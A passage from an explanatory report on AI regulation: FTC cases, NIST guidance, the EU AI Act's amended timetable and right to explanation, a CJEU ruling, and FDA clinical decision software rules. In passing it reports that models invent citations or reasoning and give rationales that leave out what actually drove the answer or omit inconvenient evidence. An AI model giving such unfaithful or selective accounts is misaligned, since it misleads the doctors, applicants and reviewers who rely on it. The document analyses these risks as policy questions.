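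Consumer protection law also limits what companies may claim about their systems. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began bringing cases over allegedly deceptive claims about AI. One led to a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had claimed without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer, according to Blanchard and colleagues. A company that advertises its answers as reliable gives users a reason to skip the check that its disclaimer recommends.

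The main American government guidance on generative AI is the *Generative AI Profile*, published in 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without penalty unless a contract or a law requires compliance. The profile advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before the system is released and while it is in use. It also warns that models can invent the reasoning or citations that appear to justify an answer, which may mislead people into trusting the answer.

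### What the EU AI Act requires now

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to disclose, explain and provide human oversight. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable. The table uses the Act's terms "provider" for the company that supplies a system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it.

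| Provision | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | In force, in a weaker form since July |
| Article 50(1) | Providers make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated content | In force, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for older systems |
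| Articles 14 and 26 | People oversee high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Not postponed by name, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

The disclosure duties apply to chatbots whatever their level of risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). They concern where a text came from, not whether it is true. A chatbot that identified itself as AI and then gave the false answer about Brazil would comply with Article 50(1).

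The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But in the experiments on warnings, people who became more doubtful often did not change their behaviour. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A deployer could still have a trained employee who clicks "approve" on hundreds of recommendations a day.

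Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This is closer to independent verification, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes the right to an explanation. When a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

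The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the amended Act, systems already on the market by then are covered by the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit scoring system in 2026 and leaves it largely unchanged might therefore never owe its customers an explanation. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

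Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires a clear and meaningful explanation but sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful. Regulators have a stronger right, because the amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems, and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to its requests.

### The case for a right to an explanation

Most of the experiments on explanations asked people about trivia, headlines or puzzles. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan is in a different position, because they know a lot about their own finances. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant and the explanation gives an annual income of €12,000. The applicant, who earns €21,000, can see that someone has swapped two digits and can prove it with a payslip, which the bank's employees didn't have in front of them. In this case the explanation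 lets the applicant check the bank's information against independent evidence. Without it, the applicant would have nothing to contest.

Explanations also help to hold organisations to account. If an employer says it rejected an applicant for lacking a degree, a court can test that reason, for example by checking whether the employer hired others without one. The court has much less to examine when the employer gives no reason.

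European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

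The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, and a persuasive paragraph written afterwards by a language model would not meet that requirement. The court's suggestion can also be tested. If a company tells an applicant that an income €3,000 higher would have secured the contract, a regulator can rerun the system with that income. This resembles the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used.

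The strongest objection to a right to an explanation is that an organisation can formally comply by supplying text that makes a wrong decision more convincing. At MIT Solve, written rationales made evaluators more willing to follow bad recommendations to reject a proposal. A rejected applicant who reads a fluent rationale may likewise decide that an appeal is hopeless. This risk is a good reason to require organisations to give the facts and figures behind a decision as well as a narrative. It is a weaker reason to abolish the right, because an applicant who receives no explanation can't find an error such as swapped digits either.

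The same explanation could help an applicant who knows their own income and mislead the bank employee who is supposed to review the decision. A law could give the applicant the full explanation but require the employee to assess the application before seeing the system's reasons. The AI Act does not require the employee to assess the application first.

### Clinical software that a doctor can review

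In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

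1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. Its purpose is to let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software outside the exemption remains legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make recommendations reviewable.

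The fourth criterion comes closer than the other rules to requiring appropriate reliance. For software to meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs, according to Frier Levitt. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information helps a doctor decide whether to use the software for a particular patient, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

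Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains the FDA's position that professionals may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation if they must make a time-critical decision. For example, a doctor treating a cardiac arrest can't stop to read a guideline, though the same software might allow a proper review the next morning. This position fits the evidence that people check when checking is easy. However, the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess what it covers.

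In another respect the new guidance is more permissive, because it reads the third criterion more loosely, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA will now also refrain from regulating software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to Hooper Lundy. A list at least shows the doctor that there are alternatives, whereas a single recommendation with a confident rationale is much closer to the one-sided explanations that increased overreliance in most of the experiments.

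Covington notes that the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software doesn't address AI specifically. In *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), Wireless Life Sciences interprets the guidance as applying the same test to generative AI as to other software, namely whether a clinician can independently assess the basis for the output.

Suppose a language model recommends a drug and writes that guidelines favour it and that the patient's kidneys can tolerate it. If "basis" means whatever caused the model to choose the drug, this rationale probably fails, because models often leave out things that changed their answers. If "basis" means the medical evidence for the recommendation, the rationale could pass by linking to the guideline and showing the kidney test result, because the doctor could then check both. Without the link or the result, it should fail on either reading, even if it is well written.

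The second reading is more practical because nobody can yet reliably produce faithful explanations, but it needs a safeguard against selective evidence. A rationale could include a real guideline but omit the patient's allergy, and a doctor who checked only the evidence on the screen would find no error. The explanation about Brazil similarly omitted the continent's total population.

The statutory test also depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on how often doctors catch its mistakes. A developer could therefore provide every recommended disclosure without testing whether doctors reject wrong recommendations. In the skin study described earlier, physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, which is somewhat reassuring. However, that system analysed photographs, so it would not have met the first criterion.

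Patients can't use the exemption's main safeguard, because it assumes a reader with professional knowledge. Covington notes that the guidance still covers only software for health professionals, not tools for patients. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources.
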